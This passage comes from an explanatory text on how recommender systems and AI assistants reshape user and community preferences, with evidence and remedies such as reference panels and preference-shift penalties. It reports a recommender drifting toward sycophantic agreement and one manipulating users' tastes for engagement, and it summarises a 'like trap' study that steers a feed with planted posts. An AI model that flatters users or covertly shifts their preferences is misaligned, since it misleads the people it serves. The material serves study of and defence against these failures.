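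Evidence that feeds change lasting attitudes is much weaker. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Guess and others that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps two weeks to three months later. They also cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so recommendations may have played a smaller role than critics had supposed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an experiment with about 2 million Twitter users in which the ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

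These results are evidence against the simple view that an algorithm greatly changes people's opinions within weeks. They are less informative about slow changes to a whole community. An experiment that gives some users a different feed doesn't change how everyone else behaves, including what politicians and other users have already learned to post. If the whole platform has drifted, both groups in the experiment will be reading posts shaped by that drift.

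### Buttons that barely work

Users who dislike where a feed is going can object. In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether objecting changes what YouTube recommends. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which gave most of them a "Stop Recommending" button. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, did nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

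| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |

The comparison with a button that did nothing is good evidence that a dislike had little effect, but it is less clear how much effect it should have. Mozilla grants in its *Quantitative study* that one rejection may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what people watch afterward may justify recommending similar videos. YouTube told *The New York Times* that its controls deliberately don't remove entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

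YouTube's argument is reasonable, since a system that obeyed every rejection would narrow what people see, as the re-ranked Twitter feeds did. But if the platform discounts rejections, it can't treat continued viewing as proof of approval. If the gardener's complaints hardly affect how often the assistant jokes, she may stop complaining and keep using it without approving of the jokes.

### Led by one's own likes

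Someone can also exploit the loop without voting. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) simulated social media users with language models, including several versions of GPT-5.4. The recommender favored posts that resembled a user's profile and recent likes. The researchers planted a series of posts that started close to the user's interests and moved away from them in small steps. Each like made the recommender more likely to show the next post in the series.

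The planted posts appeared roughly in the intended order. Depending on the model, posts from the last step filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 of 400 rounds. Many planted posts matched the user's profile too poorly to have appeared without the earlier likes. Every like came from the user, so a filter for fake accounts or dishonest votes would not flag any of them.

The study covers one kind of recommender and leaves out other users and the age and popularity of posts, any of which might have pushed the planted posts down. In the main tests, the simulated users had no memory, whereas a person might notice that the feed had become strange. The result applies most directly to AI agents that manage people's accounts, but it shows that a system can follow a user's sincere approval at each step and still end up far from the user's original interests.

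### Telling drift from legitimate change

A community's norms should be able to change, and people often come to accept something because they have been around it. If 83% of the gardeners now enjoy the jokes, their enjoyment is real, and it would be odd to discount their opinion because it is recent.

A developer can at least investigate the cause. Following the same members over time distinguishes those who changed their minds from those who left. Releasing a new version to randomly chosen groups at different times helps separate the assistant's influence from outside events, such as a television comedy that makes dark gardening humor fashionable. If approval rises just as much among members who haven't yet seen the new version, the assistant probably isn't responsible. In a forum this comparison is always imperfect, because members who don't use the assistant still read and talk to those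 who do. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting changes caused by a model's own predictions as a distinct research problem.

Knowing what caused a norm to change would not settle whether the change is legitimate. A moderator who persuades members to stop joking with people who are upset has changed the norm, and few people would object. But the moderator chose that change and gave reasons that members could dispute. An assistant may change a norm without anyone deciding on the change or giving reasons for it.

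A developer could also tell members how the norm arose and ask whether they endorse it. This would catch cases like political tweets on Twitter, where a ranking based on engagement favored content that users said they valued less. It would miss a change that had also altered the standards members use to judge it. As a further safeguard, the developer could make sure that the minority can still raise the question and that the forum can still reverse the result, which requires that members sometimes see the alternative.

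### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can compare current reactions with those of a fixed reference group. The forum could recruit members who don't use the assistant and ask them every month about the same sample of its answers. A panel of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice if approval among users has climbed to 83% while the panel has stayed near 52%. Showing that 52% is a real majority would take about 2,400 people. The panel also costs money and gradually stops representing the forum, because it excludes newcomers. Letting it overrule current members would give the founding generation a veto.

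An assistant can keep alternatives visible by sometimes choosing its behavior at random. Suppose it decides by coin flip whether to joke in 20% of conversations and follows the majority in the rest. In the small model, approval that starts at 0.52 then reaches 0.77 after ten rounds instead of 0.83, and it levels off at 0.9 instead of approaching 1. This slows the drift only a little. The greater benefit is that the assistant continues to get reactions to behavior it would otherwise have abandoned. The drawback is that one conversation in ten will still contain a joke after the forum has rejected them, and some of those jokes may reach members whose tomatoes have just died. Random exposure to dangerous advice would be unacceptable, however rare.

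A developer can also penalize a system for changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model of users on records of past interactions, then used it to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. Their training objective has three parts, in slightly simplified notation:

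E[*r*(*u*<sub>now</sub>) + *ν*<sub>1</sub>*r*(*u*<sub>start</sub>) + *ν*<sub>2</sub>*r*(*u*<sub>random</sub>)].

Each *r* is the value of the items the user chose. The first term judges them by the user's current preferences, the second by the preferences the user started with, and the third by those the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. The weights *ν*<sub>1</sub> and *ν*<sub>2</sub> set how much the last two matter. The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, weighting all three equally:

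| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender moved users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable, much as the exaggerated prediction did in the coin example. Its selections had slightly negative value by the users' initial standards. The penalty cut engagement by 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. The penalized system's total was higher partly because it was trained on that total. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users. The recommender scored 15.52 with the penalty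 and 3.36 without it.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and they had to assume how preferences lead to choices. Their baselines are also debatable. A baseline of people's starting preferences would penalize a system for introducing a gardener to orchids she comes to love. A baseline of random items is not neutral either. In the small model, fully random jokes would pull every forum toward 50% approval, including one where nearly everybody had good reason to object. The researchers present the baselines as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless or welcome changes.

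Anchoring to an earlier model limits how far the assistant's own behavior can move. Ordinary preference training penalizes a model for departing from its starting point, but if each update starts from the latest version, the anchor moves too. In the earlier example of the gardener who overwaters her tomatoes, one update of strength *β* = 10 raised the model's agreement with her from 20% to 40%. Second and third updates of the same strength, each anchored to the version before it, would raise agreement to 65% and then 83%. If all three were anchored to the original model, agreement would stay at 40%.

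That protection weakens if users' tastes change. The 40% figure holds only if agreement gets 10 percentage points more approval than correction. If users become so accustomed to agreement that the gap widens to 30 points, the model will agree 83% of the time even with a fixed anchor. The anchor also preserves the original model's faults and hinders changes the community has good reasons to want. Freezing what the system has learned, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their classifier, is the extreme case. A developer who wants the assistant to keep up with its community has to move the anchor occasionally. That decision should be based on something other than the latest approval ratings, such as the reference panel's judgments or an open discussion among members.
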